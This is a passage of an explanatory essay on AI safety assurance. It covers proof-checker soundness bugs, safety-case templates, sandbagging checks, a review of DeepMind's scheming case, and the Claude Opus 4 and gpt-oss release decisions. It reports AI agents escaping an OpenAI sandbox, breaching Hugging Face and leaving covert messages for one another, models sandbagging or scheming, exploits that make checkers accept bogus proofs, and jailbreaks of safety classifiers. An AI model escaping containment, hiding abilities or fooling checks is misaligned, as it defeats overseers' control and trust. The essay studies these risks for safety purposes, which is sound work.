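| The theory is consistent: it never proves both a statement and its negation | The theory proves everything, including that the version that adds 3 is safe |
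| The definition of safety is adequate | The counter stays within 10, but the machine it controls breaks at 8 |
| The model matches the deployed system | Another program can write to the counter's memory, a step that the proof leaves out |

#### The checker

The first condition was tested in the summer of 2026. Lean is a widely used language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a small program called the kernel does the final checking. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody had found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. Lean 4 has a different kernel, and by 2026 people could use AI systems to search it for flaws.

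On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is about whole numbers. Both the Lean kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug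 #14576*. This bug also got past the recommended procedure.

The checker Nanoda did not have the same bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a single proof could exploit one flaw in the kernel and an unrelated flaw in Nanoda. If two checkers each accept one bogus proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in a million. That calculation works for accidental mistakes, but not for proofs found by deliberately searching for ways to fool both checkers.

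Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that Nanoda accepted one of the bogus proofs too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short "checked" proof that exploited a flaw in a text-handling function outside the kernel. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because AI systems are so good at exploiting soundness bugs.

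The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that Selsam's three bugs matter only for proofs from untrusted sources, since ordinary code doesn't trigger them. A safety certificate may well come from such a source, for instance if an AI system writes the proof that its own sandbox is secure. Proofs are still useful despite these bugs, because anyone can run an old proof through a repaired checker, and a valid proof should still pass.

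The grader in an evaluation is also a checker, and OpenAI's was unsound in this sense. Agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting the intended flaw, and the grader would have counted this as success because it didn't check how they had obtained the strings.

#### The theory

For a prohibition, the theory needs only to be consistent. Suppose a theory proved that the counter never exceeds 10, although some run took it to 12. The steps of that run could be turned into a proof, in the same theory, that the counter reaches 12. The two proofs would contradict each other, so the theory would be inconsistent.

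Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so confidence in it has to come from elsewhere. *Lean4Lean* cites a proof by Carneiro that Lean's theory is consistent if a strengthened version of standard set theory is. We then have to trust that set theory, but mathematicians have studied it for much longer than anyone has studied any particular sandbox. The consistency of Lean's theory seems the least worrying of the four conditions.

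#### The definition and the deployed system

A proof that agents can't escape a sandbox depends on how someone has defined an escape. In May, agents were leaving messages for one another two weeks before any of them used the unintended route to the internet. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but a proof that none of them could reach the internet would not have ruled out those messages. No proof checker can detect that a definition is too narrow, because the proof is still valid for that definition.

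A valid proof might not have prevented the July breach either. Kang and Kim argue that the tests assumed one service could do only its intended job, when the deployed service could be made to do more. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

Many proofs can share a checker, a theory and a set of definitions, but engineers have to compare the formal model with the real system for each deployment. They also have to repeat the comparison because, as OpenAI warns in its technical report, production systems change rapidly and unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. OpenAI plans to have its own AI models continually try to break the properties that its security depends on. A developer with a proof therefore still needs tests to check whether the proof describes the running system.

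### Evidence that falls short of proof

Kang and Kim call a statement "assured" only if a formal proof of it is available, so assurance has no degrees. By this standard, the claim that a sandbox can never be escaped is no more assured after years of expert attacks than before any testing. Developers need a finer scale because they have no proof for most large systems and still have to decide what to run in them.

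OpenAI's account contains evidence of this graded kind. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and system prompt of a public product. To illustrate the effect of such a reduction, suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, independently of the others. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 86%. Cutting each agent's chance by a factor of 100 lowers this to about 2%, which is clearly preferable, though still not proof that no agent will escape.

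The July agents were not independent, because one agent's discovery helped the rest. They also differed from random tests, because they were looking for whatever the tests had missed. A failure rate measured on ordinary runs may therefore be a poor guide to the results of a determined search. The factor of 100 also comes from a single evaluation.

Kang and Kim's strict definition is right for the claim that no escape is possible, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two unproved sandboxes. Even a proof requires judgement, because if engineers are only 90% sure that their model matches the deployed network, the proof alone can't make them more than 90% confident that no escape is possible.

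Some safeguards also interfere less with an evaluation than others. Changing the prompt may affect how well a model performs, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff can run during full elicitation. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It tested them on an incident it had already studied, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

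## The UK cyber inability template: how a safety case argues from evaluations

In Britain, operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to justify running dangerous systems that nobody can prove safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, adapts this method to AI models and cyberattacks. The template sets out an inability argument, which concludes that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm. The evidence is a set of evaluations in which the model failed, so the argument has to justify concluding from those failures that every attempt would fail.

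### Where safety cases come from

Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces safety cases in the British nuclear industry to a 1965 law. The offshore industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 6, 1988, which destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted by Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. The resulting rules took effect on May 31, 1993, according to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Baily (1996), in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, explains that the rules set goals and required the regulator to accept each safety case before operations began.

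*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that leading AI developers now mention safety cases in their safety policies. But the method suits AI models less well than oil platforms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers build a conventional system to a specification and can largely treat its safety argument as settled until the design changes. AI developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, and fine-tuning or new scaffolding can change them. A company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

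### Claims, arguments and evidence

Goemans and colleagues use a notation with three parts. A *claim* is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help a beginner attack a power grid". *Evidence* is anything that directly supports a claim, such as test results or expert opinion. An *argument* connects a claim to narrower claims or to evidence.

Most of the template's arguments use *decomposition* or *substitution*. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance by replacing "the model poses no cyber risk" with one claim for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, as when evaluators test a model on practice tasks instead of real networks. Each step needs a *side-claim* to justify it. A decomposition needs the side-claim that the list of parts is complete. The substitution in this example needs the side-claim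 that the practice tasks represent the real ones well enough.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt, such as "the list omits an important type of attack", that would invalidate a step in the argument if it were true. Goemans and colleagues include defeaters in the template so that readers can see how the argument might fail.

### Four reasons why a system might not cause harm

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of safety argument and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but doesn't. In a deference argument, the head of a security company vouches for the diamond's safety, which corresponds to relying on a trusted AI adviser's judgement.

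An inability argument must hold even if the developer removes every restriction, for example by publishing the model's weights. Clymer and colleagues consider such arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as AI improves. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities the argument must rule out.

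In cybersecurity, the strongest models have already reached that point. A developer could hardly use the template for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The template remains useful for weaker models, and AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* suggests the approach should also work for other kinds of risk.

### From the top claim to the test result

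The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" numerically because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for these models. They split the claim by type of risk and develop only the part about cyberattacks.

Goemans and colleagues then divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. These two categories cover every attack by definition, but evaluators can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the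 model at all.

#### Risk models

For conventional attacks, the developer lists *risk models*, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. The template's main example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI model can't help even with these, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to be dangerous under the other risk models.

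That inference assumes that tasks harder for people are also harder for the model. But Barnett and Thiergart note that training may give AI systems a very different mix of abilities from ours. A model could fail a beginner's exercise and still manage something that experts find difficult. The developer may also not know about some attack methods because governments keep them secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

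#### Proxy tasks and thresholds

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues base the thresholds on human performance. They take "cannot uplift" to mean that a non-expert using the model still does not perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search, which they can measure in an experiment, although volunteers do not have the same motives or constraints as real attackers.

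The safety argument works only if any model that could help with the real attack can also pass the proxy task, a requirement stated in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). A very difficult proxy is therefore a poor choice, because a model might fail it and still be able to carry out the attack. Failing an easier task is stronger evidence of inability, provided the real attack depends on the skill that the task tests.

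Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters here. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and scores on separate tasks might not show what the model can do when it combines skills.

#### Elicitation and hidden ability

The developer then has to choose whether to test an agent working alone, test an agent with human help, or have volunteers attempt the tasks with the model's assistance. Testing only the chat version would not be enough, because a skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

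Finally, the developer has to argue that a low score reflects a lack of ability. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways this could be wrong. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may be sandbagging.

How hard evaluators must try to elicit dangerous capabilities depends on the attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to use the best available prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and to refine these on a separate set of practice tasks until improvements level off. Ideally, evaluators stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large gain. This stopping rule is practical, but it covers only methods the evaluators know about.

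Supervised fine-tuning is also the template's main check for sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model would need a sudden jump in capabilities to keep hiding an ability through such training, and that developers can watch for jumps by following the trend across a family of models. They also note that fine-tuning can fail if the demonstrations suit the model badly or the model does not generalise from them. The experiments with password-locked models give the check mixed support, since one demonstration was sometimes enough to recover a hidden ability but fine-tuning sometimes recovered little.

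Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately resist the training, though they still consider supervised fine-tuning a better check than reinforcement learning.

### Where failed attempts become a universal claim

The argument moves from a limited set of observations to a universal claim in five places.

| What the developer has | What the developer concludes | Assumption needed | Support in the template |
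|---|---|---|---|
| A list of risk models | No conventional attack is a concern | The list includes the easiest cases, and a model that fails these will fail the rest | Outside experts and risk research |
| Failures on two sets of tasks | The model cannot give a non-expert an apprentice's abilities in real attacks | Any model that could do so would reach the threshold on the tasks | Experiments and expert opinion |
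| Failures in a few test setups | The model would fail however an attacker set it up | The setups cover the ways an attacker might use it | Expert opinion |
| Failures with the procedures tried | The model would fail with every procedure the attacker might use | The elicitation was adequate | Documentation, independent review, public leaderboards and fine-tuning |
| Reasons to rule out insufficient effort and sandbagging | No other cause hid the capability | These are the only important causes | None |

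Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they give no evidence for the last assumption. It seems to be false, because a model may also fail when the technique that would bring out its ability does not exist yet, even if the evaluators worked as hard as anyone could and the model held nothing back.

The template also treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could use probabilities. This would make a large difference, because if a developer is 90% sure of each of the five assumptions and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If the doubts are related, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

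### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, they identify three core assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones.
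- The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse. But as in their other paper, they see no clear way to justify the claim that elicitation was adequate for a model acting on its own.

A safety claim about future models needs seven further assumptions. One is that early warning signs appear far enough ahead of the dangerous capability for the next round of tests to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently predict how large this gap will be, or whether there will be one.

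They propose letting regulators halt development when a developer's justifications are inadequate. Evaluations would still be worth running, but developers could not use them to argue that a model is safe. Under this rule, the template's unsupported assumption about the causes of missed capability would be a serious problem. Goemans and colleagues are more lenient because they believe even an imperfect safety case makes developers reason more carefully.

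AISI's position falls between these two. It considers the template a good argument for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence should decrease as scores approach the threshold. This seems right, because a small amount of missed capability matters much more when a model is close to the threshold. So evidence about elicitation that is adequate for a model far below the threshold can be inadequate for one near it.

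### A new tool as a defeater

Suppose a regulator accepts a safety case in January, and someone publishes a better agent program in March. The January scores are still correct, but the developer can no longer assume that the evaluators used the best available procedures, so the new program is a defeater even before anyone tries it on the model. If someone tries it and the model exceeds the threshold, that run is a witness showing that the inability claim is false.

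Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% without changing the model, which shows how large the effect can be. A developer who had argued from the 5% score that the model could not reach 50% would have been wrong.

#### Safety margins

Developers can prepare for better tools by keeping a safety margin below the dangerous level. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason and because some attackers will have secret tools or private training data.

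The margin depends on whether the developer measures the gain in percentage points or as a ratio. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% by 66 percentage points, or about 14-fold. A developer with a danger threshold of 50% could not leave room for another 66-point gain. To allow for another 14-fold gain, the developer would set the pass mark at $50/14.2 \approx 3.5\%$, and GPT-4 Turbo would have failed because its original score was above that mark.

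Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by difficulty instead. Evaluators would build a series of increasingly difficult tasks that ends with the dangerous one, and see how far the model gets. Even when every score on the dangerous task is zero, this can distinguish a model that almost succeeds from one that fails at the first step.

#### Expiry dates and re-evaluation

An expiry date limits how much can change before the next test. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for a fixed period of deployment, and a developer needs a new assessment to extend it. They also want independent auditors to keep checking whether the argument holds and to revoke the certificate if it does not.

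Some events should lead to a new assessment before the expiry date, such as a model update, a new use, a sudden rise in test scores or the release of a better agent program. These triggers help only if someone notices the event and the developer can still restrict the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards for agent software, but a tool that an attacker keeps secret won't appear there, so the developer has to rely on the safety margin in that case.

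With a margin and an expiry date, the developer only has to assume that no new procedure will raise the score by more than the margin before the certificate expires, rather than that none will raise it at all. This is still a claim about all untried procedures, but developers can compare the margin with the gains from past tools.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

The people who assess a safety case may not notice when it omits an important threat. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so the regulator can weigh the two cases against each other.

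*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review of this kind. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, about four person-months in total, on a safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

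DeepMind's first premise is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If both are true, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but they had several concerns about it:

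- **Scope.** The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, while the supporting text dealt only with harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had supported a release decision or was only a research exercise.
- **System definition.** It was unclear whether "the model" included scaffolding, memory and tools. The reviewers described a deployed system with eleven components, and found that DeepMind had mainly tested one of them, the language model itself.
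- **Environment.** The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- **Duration.** DeepMind extended the case to immediate successors within four months, without measurable conditions for when it would stop applying. Meanwhile, its developers would be working to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but weaken the argument.
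- **Evidence.** The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that harm requires stealth at the level of top humans. Software errors have caused large-scale harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than 460 million dollars after 45 minutes of mistaken orders.

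These examples show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do great damage. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' one-billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Still, they cast doubt on DeepMind's supporting claim that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm.

That claim about oversight makes the argument partly a control argument, because DeepMind was relying on its oversight as well as on the model's inability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that this matters to customers, who get the model without DeepMind's oversight. They also expect inability arguments will no longer work for the most capable models, and cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence.

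DeepMind had listed better scaffolding and sandbagging as possible defeaters, but the reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risk or explanation of why it was acceptable. They argued that behavioural tests alone could not provide enough assurance. Industries with comparable hazards typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

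The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had unpublished supporting material, and they applied the standards of a release decision to a document that may not have been meant for one. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. But their objections to the wording are hard to dismiss, because nobody can check a claim about a system whose boundaries are unclear.

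### A worked certificate

In their later paper, Barrett and colleagues give an example of a more precise claim. An imaginary robotics company wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, and the claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty. The company defines the agent by its model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can no longer add code to the company's products until it passes a new check.

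The company divides the permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for scheming and mistakes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has derived the overall figure or gathered the evidence needed to support it.

A certificate based on capability evaluations can make a narrower claim that evaluators can test. The certificate below is for an imaginary model, and all its figures are invented.

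| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System | The weights of model M, version 3.1, with its safety filters switched off |
| Elicitation set | (1) A plain prompt with a command line; (2) agent program A, version 2.4, with a web browser and a debugger; (3) program A directing five copies of the model; (4) program A after one fine-tuning run on 500 expert solutions to other tasks |
| Budget | Ten attempts at each task, with 50 million tokens per attempt |
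| Tasks | 160 capture-the-flag tasks, drawn at random from a large private collection |
| Danger threshold | Solving 40% of the tasks, as cybersecurity apprentices did without AI |
| Result | None of the four procedures solved any task |
| Confidence | 95% confidence that each procedure would solve less than 2.7% of the collection |
| Declared assumptions | A model that could help with a real attack would reach 40% on these tasks; the model did not sandbag through fine-tuning; no attacker's method will raise its score more than 14-fold before expiry |
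| Expiry | 90 days after the tests |
| Earlier re-evaluation | Any change to the weights, a new use, or a public agent program that outperforms program A on similar tasks |

The confidence figure comes from the zero-failure bound, with solved tasks counted as failures. Dividing the permitted 5% error among four procedures leaves 1.25% for each, so the bound is $1 - 0.0125^{1/160} \approx 0.027$. A 14-fold gain would raise this 2.7% to about 38%, still below the threshold, but a 20-fold gain would raise it to 54% and violate the certificate's third assumption.

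The tests would take 6,400 attempts and cost about $64,000, not counting the fine-tuning or the experts' time. This assumes about $10 per attempt, the average AISI paid for its runs with 50 million tokens.

A reader can infer the certificate's limits from its entries. It covers only one fine-tuning run, and another might recover more capability, as happened with the locked Mistral models. It also covers only agents working alone, so evaluators would need a separate experiment to measure how well a non-expert could do with the model's help.

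The developer may treat the test result as evidence about what attackers can do only until that permission expires. The result itself still holds after that, because the four procedures and their budgets are fixed.

"The model is safe" has no such limits, so the same events affect it differently:

| Event | Effect on the certificate | Effect on "the model is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent program solves half the tasks with version 3.1 | The result for the four procedures stands, but the developer can no longer use it to argue inability | Becomes doubtful, though the statement includes no threshold for deciding |
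| The developer releases version 3.2 | Does not cover the new version | Unclear, because the statement names no version |
| The model gives someone useful instructions for making a bomb | None, because the certificate covers only cyberattacks | Shows that the statement is false |
| Ninety days pass without a new test | The certificate expires | None, because the statement has no date |

To support the claim "the model is safe" in the same way, a developer would need a certificate for every serious kind of harm. The developer would also have to make the two assumptions at the top of Goemans and colleagues' template, that the list of harms is complete and that the risks remain acceptable when added together.

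## Two release decisions of 2025: Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

Every test score in the invented certificate was zero, but real developers often have to decide whether to release a model when its scores are close to the danger threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not show that the model lacked a dangerous capability in biology. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, arguing that the model stayed below its threshold even after training meant to make it as dangerous as possible.

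### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties safeguards to capabilities through AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company must also apply ASL-3 safeguards if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic therefore needs evidence that a model lacks these capabilities before it can leave the safeguards off, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

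In the model's system card, a report published with the release, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test is evidence that the model is below the threshold, and a high score on a rule-in test is evidence that the model has crossed it. The table gives the main biology results for Claude Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time.

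| Evaluation | Bars | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Expert-written weapons questions | 27 of 33 answered at least as well as experts | 17 | 17 |
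| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. That is below the 2.8 bar, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. The groups were small, and each average has an uncertainty of ±13 percentage points, so the ratio could be as low as 50/38 ≈ 1.3 or as high as 76/12 ≈ 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but with this much uncertainty, a result 10% below the bar is weak evidence that the true ratio is below it.

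The trial could hardly have shown that the model *had* crossed the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been a fourfold improvement, short of the 5× bar.

Opus 4 passed the rule-in bar on the first virology task. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, because written tasks are an imperfect substitute for laboratory work and other results were lower. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model for three days. They found substantially greater risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

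Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, but its evidence was less conclusive than "ruled out" suggests. Both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle zone that called for further evaluation. The company relied on Deloitte's milder findings and on the planning trial, which used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

### Ruling out the next level

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4, whose threshold concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. So the release did depend on a claim about what the model could not do, but at a higher threshold than ASL-3's.

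One piece of evidence was a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, about the same as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, which averaged 0.41. When Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right, a difficulty that also arises with medical questions. That reasoning applies better to an amateur than to a state programme, which might have the experts and laboratories to check some of the answers. Anthropic treated the test as only weak evidence and also relied on two days of questioning by an expert and on six computational tasks. The models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of the six tasks.

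### Why Anthropic acted without a finding

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to have safeguards in place for its next most advanced model before it needed them, and expected to improve them through use. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told a reporter that the company was not sure Opus 4 was risky, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*).

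The decision was also reversible. If Opus 4 had turned out to be below the threshold, Anthropic could have removed the safeguards, having wasted some computing power and wrongly blocked some requests. Withholding necessary safeguards could have done far more harm.

However, safeguards need a universal claim of their own. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate models that block dangerous exchanges about biological weapons. They have to withstand universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's protections. Outside testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it fixed. The company aimed to respond to new ones within days or weeks. A developer that hosts a model can do this, so it needs to claim only that it will catch and close gaps quickly enough, not that there are none.

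### Training gpt-oss towards its worst case

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on classifiers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. They used a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

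They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods in two stages:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability did not suffer.
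2. They trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version practised with a web browser and specialist data. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 capture-the-flag tasks with a command line and a browser.

For comparison, they tested OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

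| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| With gpt-oss before this training | Large gains on several tests, partly because refusals stopped | Slight gain on professional-level tasks, within the margin of error |
| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on three; similar on average on four outside tests | Worse on every test |
| With open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

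Evaluators need to remove a model's refusals before measuring its capabilities. On one biology test requiring long written answers, for example, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, but after further training it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

The cybersecurity version improved little because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks, and the browser hardly helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. All the models scored zero in five simulated networks unless the researchers gave them hints. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor a scaffold that had the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points.

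Repeated attempts were more effective. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts per task would raise the success rate on professional-level tasks to 75%. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

### The argument for release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the danger, because another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.

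The first argument depends partly on o3 being below High. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* disputes that OpenAI had shown this. OpenAI reported that o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three, but did not explain how these results implied that o3 was below High. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, similarity to o3 is not reassuring. The threshold was also close, since by July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

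The second argument is stronger in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, which would probably have raised those models' worst-case scores and reduced gpt-oss's lead. But comparing each release with the last can permit a slow rise in danger. If every new open model may exceed the best existing one by two points, ten releases can raise the level by 20 points without a single large step. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

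Wallace and colleagues also list ways their tests may have fallen short of the worst case. They had limited training data and simple scaffolds, and they did not train the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The filtering seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data. They take this as a hint that attackers would gain little by training the model on the missing documents, but they didn't test this.

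### What changes when weights are public

Let $E_t$ be the procedures that people can apply to a model at time $t$. For a hosted model, the developer can make this set smaller. It can limit the length of runs, stop offering fine-tuning, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people who have copies can keep using every procedure that already works and can add new ones, so

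$$E_t \subseteq E_{t+1} \subseteq E_{t+2} \subseteq \cdots$$

As in the opening section, the highest success rate over a growing set of elicitation methods can never fall. A claim that nobody can make gpt-oss dangerous therefore has to hold for every later scaffold, training method and dataset, but OpenAI could test only those that existed in August 2025. Nobody has to report new attempts to OpenAI, and an attacker's budget buys more as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $250,000 in 2029.

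The danger added by one set of weights won't necessarily keep growing. If a more capable open model appears, most attackers will use that instead, and improvements to the old model will matter less. The absolute claim that the model can't cause a certain harm becomes more doubtful as techniques improve, but the comparative claim that it adds little to what attackers already have can become easier to defend as alternatives improve.

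OpenAI used a more demanding form of elicitation than Anthropic, but it also needed its result to hold for longer because it could not retrieve the weights after release. If the result turned out to be wrong, OpenAI could publish a warning, whereas Anthropic could correct the mistake. Evidence that is good enough for a hosted model may therefore be too weak for an open-weight one, even if both models get the same scores.

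### The EU Code of Practice

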